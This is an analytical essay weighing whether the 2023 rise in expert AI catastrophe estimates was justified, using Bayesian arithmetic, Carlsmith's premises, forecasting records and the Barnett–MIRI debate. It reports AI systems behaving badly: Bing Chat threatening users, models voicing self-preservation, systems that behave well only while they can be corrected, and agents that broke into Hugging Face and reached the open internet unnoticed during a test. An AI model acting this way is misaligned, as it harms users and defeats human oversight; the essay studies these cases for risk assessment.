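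His argument explains how a calm estimate can be too low, but it doesn't show that his was. With flying, we can use accident statistics to decide which feeling to distrust, but we have nothing similar for machines smarter than people. His appeal to more data also doesn't fit the 2023 models well, because by his own account he learned little from them that he hadn't expected. Another of his comparisons seems to weaken his argument. He says that a journalist may have the accurate casualty count, but that he trusts the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty means. A catastrophe estimate is much more like the count. Someone close to the danger may learn how much a catastrophe would matter without learning how likely it is.

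### How far can we trust their reasons?

People don't always know what changed their minds. Carlsmith could tell that the new models had moved him more than they should have only because he had worked out beforehand what he expected. Someone who hadn't done that might have reacted just as strongly and attributed the reaction to the evidence. If Hinton had been shaken mainly by a model's fluency and had then found a good argument about copying, he might sincerely remember the argument as the cause. Neither his interviews nor Bengio's essay can rule out this kind of mistake.

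The researchers' accounts are more useful for their reasoning, which others can check regardless of what prompted it. For example, Hinton's point that digital copies of a model can share what they learn is true even if he thought about it only because PaLM had unnerved him. The critics are right only if the models' fluency explains almost all of the change in the researchers' views. That is hard to believe of Hinton or Bengio, who both describe specific technical considerations. It is easier to believe of Hofstadter, although he would reply that coherent language is good evidence of thought.

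Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter all mention a range of 5 to 20 years, but these aren't three separate estimates. Bengio had drawn on Hinton's talk, and Hofstadter told Kim that he had watched an interview with Hinton. All three also attracted attention because they had changed their minds, while LeCun, who knew the same systems, was not alarmed.

An exact test of whether their updates were proportionate would need the probabilities they held beforehand. "Decades to centuries" is not a probability. Bengio's later range means that he gave human-level AI at least a 90% chance of arriving within 20 years. How surprising the new evidence had to be depends on a starting figure that his essay doesn't give:

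| Possible earlier chance of human-level AI within 20 years | Multiple needed to reach 90% | Highest probability he could have given the new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 5.6% |
| 10% | 9 | 11% |
| 30% | 3 | 33% |

Moderately surprising news would have been enough at 30%, but at 5% he would have had to think the news very unlikely. "Completely unexpected" suggests a low probability, but people often say that about things they would have given a fair chance if asked beforehand.

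There is even less data on catastrophe. Fortune (2026) gives Hinton's estimate as a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within 30 years, but he says he used to ignore the possibility. Ignoring it isn't the same as giving it a probability of zero, which no evidence could raise. Bengio's essay about his change of mind gives no probability of catastrophe for either date. Only Carlsmith recorded estimates for both, and most of the rise came from rethinking the question.

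Other people's forecasts are a partial substitute. In summer 2022, AI Impacts' median respondent thought machines would need ten more years to give good answers to questions with no definite answer. That makes it easier to believe Bengio when he says ChatGPT's command of language surprised him and many others. Metaculus forecasters moved their dates after PaLM, so Hinton wasn't alone in finding that model important. Hofstadter made a dated prediction of his own in the June 2022 essay, which put machine consciousness at least decades away and didn't mention the chance of a catastrophe.

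## Does faster progress than expected justify a higher estimate of catastrophe?

Faster progress than expected usually justifies a somewhat higher catastrophe estimate, but seldom one several times higher. A catastrophe would require somebody to build much more powerful systems, and those systems would then have to cause a disaster. A surprising MMLU score is evidence about what AI systems can do, which mostly affects estimates of how soon the more powerful systems will arrive. How likely those systems are to cause a disaster depends on whether developers can control them and how careful companies are, and the evidence from GPT-4-level systems is mixed on both.

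### Arrival and danger

Let E be the early arrival of powerful AI, say by 2040, and C a catastrophe. The total probability of C is

P(C) = P(E) × P(C|E) + P(not E) × P(C|not E)

Suppose someone thinks early arrival is 30% likely. They put the chance of disaster at 20% if powerful AI comes early, because people will have had less time to prepare, and at 5% otherwise. Their catastrophe estimate should be

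30% × 20% + 70% × 5% = 9.5%

Surprising test scores then persuade them that early arrival is 60% likely. If they still think each case is as dangerous as before, their new estimate is

60% × 20% + 40% × 5% = 14%

Doubling the chance of early arrival raises the total risk by only about half. Even certainty of early arrival would bring it to 20%. Someone who started with these numbers and now says 30% must also have changed their mind about how dangerous powerful AI would be.

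The rise in the estimate of catastrophe equals the change in the chance of early arrival (30 percentage points) multiplied by the difference in danger between early and later arrival (15 points), which gives 4.5 points. Someone who thinks powerful AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives should not raise their estimate. This may partly explain why surveyed researchers moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier in 2023 but hardly changed their extinction estimates. AI Impacts' two older extinction questions set no deadline, so an earlier arrival date need not change the answer.

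The timing of advanced AI's arrival matters more when the question has a deadline. If the question is about a catastrophe by 2040, AI that arrives after 2040 adds nothing to the estimate, and expecting faster progress doubles the same person's estimate from 6% to 12%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divides the path to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how power over people would help them carry those plans out.

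Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to do the same. They worked alone, then discussed the questions as a team, and gave their final answers in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
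| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
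| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's last five figures multiply to 7.9%, so becoming surer that people could build such systems could not alone have raised his estimate above that. His later revision to above 10% had to come from the other premises, and he had indeed stopped believing the roughly 92% chance of safety that his numbers had implied.

Modest changes to the premises would double Carlsmith's estimate. Adding ten percentage points to each of the second through fifth premises, while leaving the probability of arrival at 65%, gives 10.4%. Carlsmith found that low and high values for the premises produced totals from about 1% to about 40%, and that his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. So his revision was small compared with the uncertainty he had already admitted.

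Multiplying six probabilities may also bias the result downward, because people are reluctant to call any single step nearly certain and each added step tends to lower the answer. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland similarly thinks readers would give higher estimates if Carlsmith had asked how people might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of how they might avoid catastrophe. Carlsmith also gives two reasons his estimate may be too high. He was describing "a very specific way things could go", and most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

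The superforecasters thought powerful systems were more likely to arrive than Carlsmith had, but gave a much lower chance of catastrophe. Their overall estimate implies a risk of about 1.25% if the systems arrive, so becoming certain of arrival would raise that overall estimate by only a quarter of a percentage point. They disagreed with him most about whether misbehaving systems would do enormous damage and whether people would then fail to stop them. Carlsmith's figures for those two premises multiply to 26%, about twenty times the product of the superforecasters' figures.

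The 1% estimate is not very robust, though. The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%. In response to a separate question, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. That is close to Carlsmith's original estimate of the risk if AGI arrives, although the later deadline allows more time for a catastrophe.

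Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he thought their record was less proven on long-term questions. He also regards the last premise as largely a matter of ethics, where a forecasting record is little help.

### Does GPT-4's grasp of human values reduce the danger?

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 was evidence of a smaller danger. His essay, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, is about Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had warned of AI catastrophe for many years. They had written a lot about *value identification*, the problem of giving a machine an explicit way to tell outcomes people want from outcomes they don't.

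Yudkowsky gave the example of someone who wants their mother out of a burning building and wishes for her to be further from its centre, so a genie throws her out. Soares used the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

GPT-4 seldom makes mistakes like these. Barnett observed that it generally does what people intend, even when their literal words would allow something else, and that it gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. He expected that developers would soon be able to ask a similar model whether an outcome was good and get answers about as reliable as an average person's, which would roughly solve value identification. He argued that MIRI had described two hard problems, specifying a good goal and getting a machine to pursue it, and that if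 the first was easier than MIRI had thought, MIRI should be somewhat more hopeful overall. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that anyone at MIRI had expected AI never to understand them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He thinks the hard part is shaping what the machine prefers. A con artist, for example, may understand a victim's values very well without wanting to serve them.

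Bensinger compared consulting GPT-4 to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good. Such a call would also be easy to program, but nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Another commenter called the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the phone would be slow and lack context, while developers can build a language model into the system that makes decisions. This is a good answer to Bensinger but not to Yudkowsky, because a system could have excellent moral advice available at every step and still pursue something else.

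It is also unclear how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4's apparent ethics might be fake, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour carries over to new situations, as one would expect in a person. He adds that this doesn't show it will be easy to align machines smarter than people, which means giving them aims that match ours.

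Vojta Kovarik, who thought Barnett had misrepresented MIRI, went further than Yudkowsky and granted that current models do care about our preferences. In his view, the worry was always whether powerful systems would care *robustly*, meaning that they would have no competing aims, behave well in unfamiliar situations, and still do so when much more capable. He said he would be more hopeful if developers could make models that users couldn't trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters. This is one of the few tests proposed in the exchange that researchers could run on existing models.

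Good behaviour in ordinary use may be especially weak evidence about more capable systems. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists several preconditions for the dangerous case, including that some systems can distinguish training from use. Such a system could behave well while its developers can correct it and stop once they can't.

Barnett still has a point about the order in which AI gained its abilities. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that the two of them hadn't expected AI to handle language this well before it could match people at general science. Developers therefore have systems that understand instructions but are still too weak to be very dangerous, and they can use these systems in safety research. Someone on MIRI's side replied that this was a small reason for hope, and that the opacity of modern neural networks was a much larger reason for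 pessimism.

Even a small reassurance could offset much of the effect of faster progress. Suppose the person in the earlier example thinks behaviour as good as GPT-4's was 60% likely if powerful AI would prove catastrophic and 90% likely if it wouldn't. The likelihood ratio is two thirds. Their estimate of the danger falls from 20% to about 14% if powerful AI comes early, and from 5% to about 3.4% otherwise. With early arrival now at 60%, the total is

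60% × 14.3% + 40% × 3.4% ≈ 9.9%

which is almost exactly where they began. These numbers are invented, and someone who agrees with Yudkowsky would choose a ratio close to 1. But a person could reasonably have been astonished by GPT-4 and left their catastrophe estimate alone.

### What Bing's behaviour showed

Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave people a reason to think the danger was greater. Kevin Roose's conversation with it was one of many strange ones in February 2023. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected screenshots in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. In one, the chatbot told a user who had published its hidden instructions, "My rules are more important than not harming you". In another, a user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing, and the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and said, "You have not been a good user".

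Hubinger was surprised at how badly Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have trained the chatbot. He also raised the more worrying possibility that Bing used a larger model than ChatGPT and that such behaviour is harder to remove from larger models. In the comments on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern suggested a simpler explanation, that Microsoft had hurriedly adapted an early GPT-4 and left out the training on human ratings that had made ChatGPT polite. He later added that this had been confirmed.

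So the hostile Bing and the helpful GPT-4 that impressed Barnett were versions of the same model with different training. This is mildly reassuring about the training, which evidently works well enough to make the model helpful instead of hostile in ordinary use. But Microsoft released Bing without that training, which is less reassuring about companies. Gwern also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft the model needed more training to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses".

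Earlier research by the AI company Anthropic was at best a partial prediction of Bing's behaviour. It found that larger models playing an assistant were more likely to express a desire for self-preservation, which fits Bing's threats, but the effect was modest. Before any training on human ratings, the largest models chose the self-preserving answer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The research also found that large models tend to agree with whatever the user believes, whereas Bing became notorious for arguing. When a commenter pointed out this mismatch, Gwern replied that Bing was usually polite until somebody started a quarrel.

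Microsoft, at least, could have known about the problem. Mikhail Parakhin, a manager responsible for the chatbot, called it "a genuine surprise" and said that a version had run in several countries for a year without one complaint of this kind. But *20th February 2023* (Willison, 2023) links to a complaint about a rude, argumentative Bing chatbot that a user in India posted on Microsoft's own forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. The surprise is therefore stronger evidence that Microsoft wasn't watching closely than that the model was unpredictable.

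Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thought Bing Chat was poor evidence that AI systems were developing dangerous goals. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, he guessed that the chatbot was acting out a kind of story found in its training text, and that more training might easily fix the behaviour. He was more troubled that nobody could clearly explain it, and that competition might lead companies to rush out far more powerful systems in the same way. *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* (2023), from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, likewise treats the episode as a little evidence about how careful large companies will be.

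Corporate carelessness is relevant to Carlsmith's fourth premise because systems can do damage only if somebody deploys them. But he had written in 2021 that less responsible developers would take such risks and pressure others to follow. Someone who shared that view, and had put a 70% chance on a large company soon releasing a chatbot this badly prepared, could raise their catastrophe estimate by a factor of at most about 1.4 when it happened. Carlsmith also expected people to correct small failures before large ones occurred, and within weeks Microsoft was considering tighter limits on the chatbot.

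Gwern doubts that events like this can settle anything. People often say they will take AI risk seriously after a "warning shot", but nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so a sceptic can always call it a minor bug that somebody will soon patch. He is probably right about how people react, but they could avoid the problem by writing down in advance which failures they would count as evidence, as Kovarik did for successes.

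### Can forecasting success settle the dispute?

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the more accurate participants in its 2022 tournament, the XPT, gave higher or lower estimates of various long-run risks. It measured accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so participants' accuracy on these questions gives others little basis for choosing between high and low risk estimates.

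The tournament's two main groups were similarly accurate but disagreed about extinction risk. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert gave human extinction from any cause a 6% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%.

The superforecasters' underestimates of AI performance on MATH and MMLU are therefore not enough reason to dismiss their low estimates of risk. Their excellent record on other subjects doesn't show that those estimates are right, either. The evidence for both conclusions is limited because participants differed little in accuracy, which makes any correlation between accuracy and views about AI risk hard to detect, and because many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. Accuracy on AI questions alone might be more closely related to those views.

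In Epoch AI's survey of forecasts about AI progress in 2025, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. So a year of results can fail to settle even disagreements about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, and this survey didn't test views about danger.

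Forecasters can agree about every benchmark score and still disagree about whether powerful systems would seek control and whether people could stop them. In spring 2023, the concerned and sceptical forecasters looked for near-term questions that might bring their views closer. One of the best they found was expected to close only about one point of a roughly 20-point gap, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The main XPT questions on AI that resolve in 2030 are about when advanced systems will arrive and how much they will have changed the economy, so the answers will again be better evidence of how fast AI is progressing than of how dangerous it is.

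## Did the 2023 changes reverse afterwards?

Most of the 2023 changes did not reverse. By December 2024, surveyed AI researchers expected high-level machine intelligence five years sooner than they had in 2023, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster had risen from 5% to 10%. The clearest reversal was on Metaculus, where the predicted date for weakly general AI returned to what it had been nine days after ChatGPT came out.

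### What a reversal would show

If people raised their estimates of catastrophe in 2023 mainly because chatbots were new, most of that increase should have disappeared as they got used to them. If people reacted too little in 2023, their estimates should have kept rising as they caught up. If they reacted by about the right amount, later changes should be as likely to reverse the 2023 rise as to add to it.

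Later changes in estimates don't reliably show whether forecasters overreacted in 2023, because new evidence kept arriving. Suppose someone's catastrophe estimate rose from 5% to 20% that year, when the evidence justified only 10%. Without new evidence, their estimate should drift back to 10%. But new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 would raise a 10% estimate to 20%, so they would be right to stay at 20%, and their later estimates would not reveal the overreaction. A fall can also mislead. Some of the worried forecasters who lowered their estimates in spring 2023 did so because governments had begun to pay attention, rather than because they had calmed down.

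### Timelines since 2023

Metaculus has kept the same two questions open throughout. The table also shows Metaculus users' forecast of the gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI | Months from weakly general AI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | About mid-2025 | About 2033 | 42.6 |
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 | 42.2 |
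| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 28.1 |

In December 2022, before Bing's strange conversations and GPT-4, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was October 2027. It was October 2027 again in February 2025, so the cut made in early 2023 had fully reversed. By June 2026 Metaculus users had delayed the date further, to June 2028, before bringing it forward by almost ten months. The much larger cut they made in spring 2022, before ChatGPT, has lasted. The forecasts on this question therefore behaved as the debunking charge would predict, because only the cut made after ChatGPT reversed.

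A less psychological explanation is that forecasters whose median was mid-2025 saw a 50% chance that the date would pass with no announcement, and they had to choose a later one as it approached. The date can also move later while AI improves quickly, because nobody bothers to build one system that meets all the criteria.

Forecasts of general AI, which has to do much more, did not reverse. They stayed roughly where they had been just after GPT-4's release for two years, and the latest Metaculus forecast is more than a year and a half earlier. Forecasters have also become more certain. The middle half of the forecast now runs from March 2028 to October 2036, a span of under nine years, compared with 35 years in April 2022. The forecasts are still not quite consistent. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the forecast for general AI,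 even though general AI is less demanding.

The surveyed researchers' forecasts kept moving earlier after 2023. AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian financial news article, the date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2047 in the October 2023 survey to 2042, which shortened the wait from 24 years to 18. The date for machines that can do every occupation moved from 2116 to 2098. If the 13-year shift in 2023 had been a passing reaction to chatbots, some of it should have reversed within those fourteen months.

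Only 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied this time, down from 15%, leaving 1,580 respondents after it removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts also thinks the sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. If their absence affects the forecast dates, it probably makes them later.

### Catastrophe estimates since 2023

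The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the change in answers to the survey's broad question, which asked about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Researchers like round numbers, so the median tends to be 5% or 10% and can move between them when few people change their answers. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, just enough to put the median there. The mean for the broad version rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. If the answers were as spread out as in 2023 and at most half of the 1,489 respondents got this version, the standard error of that change is at least one percentage point, so chance could nearly explain it. A drop in the response rate might also have increased the share of respondents with a special interest in AI safety.

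Researchers' estimates of catastrophe hardly moved in 2023, when the chatbots were new, and may have risen slightly over the following year. This counts against the charge that the estimates were a reaction to novelty, since they should then have risen in 2023 and fallen afterwards. The researchers have not converged either. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more.

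Some later figures look much higher because they describe smaller disasters. In late 2025, MIT researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and the experts judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the study counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so a cyberattack that expensive would qualify.

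No pollster seems to have repeated a 2023 question to the public with the same wording. In April 2023, YouGov found 46% of Americans at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In October 2025 it asked 1,770 Americans how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% answered somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). One question was about concern and the other about likelihood, so the seven-point difference isn't a measured rise. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk, but the poll came just after well-publicised warnings from people in the industry.

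In these polls, fear of AI doesn't seem to have faded as people used it. In the October 2025 poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, so many respondents must have found chatbots useful and still thought AI might destroy humanity. But this doesn't seem to be a pressing worry for most people. In 2025, only about 0.6% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

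### The people who spoke out

Geoffrey Hinton has not retreated. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their* reports. His better-known figure is 10% to 20% within 30 years. A steady risk of 10% per decade would come to

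1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

over 30 years, so he may have become more worried. Or he may think most of the danger lies in the next ten years, in which case the two figures agree. He was also endorsing a number that an Anthropic researcher had made famous that week, and he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

Yoshua Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon", but he didn't give a probability. Douglas Hofstadter is the closest example of someone whose concern faded. He came to find chatbots' text emptier, but that doesn't necessarily mean he thought they were less dangerous.

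Two people who had shortened their timelines in 2022 became even more alarmed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has since left OpenAI, wrote in autumn 2026 that he now expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027. Ajeya Cotra, now at the research group METR, wrote that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Both quotations come from Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which chose them from among the most alarmed people in the field. The usual view in the field is that such risks are a few years off. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

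At least some of this was a response to new evidence. On 5 November METR reported that AI development at Anthropic, as measured by test scores, was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping. As Mother Jones notes, Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check how strong the evidence is.

Public debate about AI risk cooled, then heated up again in the summer of 2026. According to a Bloomberg analysis that Insider.gr published in Greek in September 2026, the "doomers" had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. Then, in late July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. Perhaps the excitement of 2023 wore off and an actual incident revived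 the subject. People who became worried about AI in August 2026 were responding to much more direct evidence of danger than a fluent conversation with a chatbot.

### How later forecasts of AI's abilities fared

Forecasts for 2025 give little sign that people came away from 2023 with an inflated idea of AI, which would have made their forecasts too high. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, gathered predictions from 421 people. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. Epoch AI found that, despite their alarm, they had not exaggerated what AI would do overall. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were seven points too high on a set of real programming tasks and about thirteen too low on a test of ordinary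 computer use.

The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the tests. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, which it did. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

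Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider range of people on the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic: what they said would happen in six months generally took six to 18. Some of the forecasts he compared with results were these:

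| Forecast | Who made it | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task AI can complete 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

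The last row comes from the same AI Impacts survey that put HLMI in 2042. The researchers had shortened their timelines twice and were still 28 years out. Other experts were divided. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which one quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040 and another quarter gave it only 30%.

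Todd's own FrontierMath forecast, made in August 2025, was too low. His figure for the end of 2026 was below what the AI Digest's forecasters had predicted for the end of 2025. He explains that he hadn't known whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and often split the difference with the older trend. He also hadn't realized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

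His conclusion has exceptions. Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Events have also moved at only 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario of very rapid progress that Kokotajlo led. Todd isn't a neutral scorer, because he had argued publicly that AGI was possible by 2030 and was judging his own predictions among others, but the benchmark results don't depend on his opinion.

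### Fast progress and catastrophe are separate claims

The later record is good evidence that many people in 2023 still expected too little of AI. In October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release, researchers thought AI was 22 years from proving publishable theorems. Todd reports that by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Exceptions include the Metaculus users who expected weakly general AI by mid-2025 and anyone who expected the economy to change quickly. Hanania accepts in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are.

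None of this shows that anyone's catastrophe estimate was correct. The absence of a catastrophe doesn't show much either. Take someone who in 2023 gave extinction a 15% chance within 30 years and thought every year equally dangerous. Three safe years rule out a tenth of that risk, so their estimate should fall to

(0.15 × 0.9) / (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85) ≈ 13.7%

and by less if they thought the danger would come later, with more capable systems.

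Metaculus users expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) around 2030, but the 168 who have forecast whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI put the chance at 1%. That figure is somewhat suspect, because if humans did go extinct, no one would be left to penalize the forecasters who had predicted survival.

The Hugging Face break-in is more direct evidence of danger than any test score. It resembles the kind of demonstration that sceptical forecasters said in 2023 would change their minds, though it fell well short of a system that copies itself and resists shutdown. But it can't justify a belief formed three years earlier. Someone who said 10% in 2023 because a chatbot had unnerved them, and says 10% now because of what those agents did, has a better reason for the same estimate.
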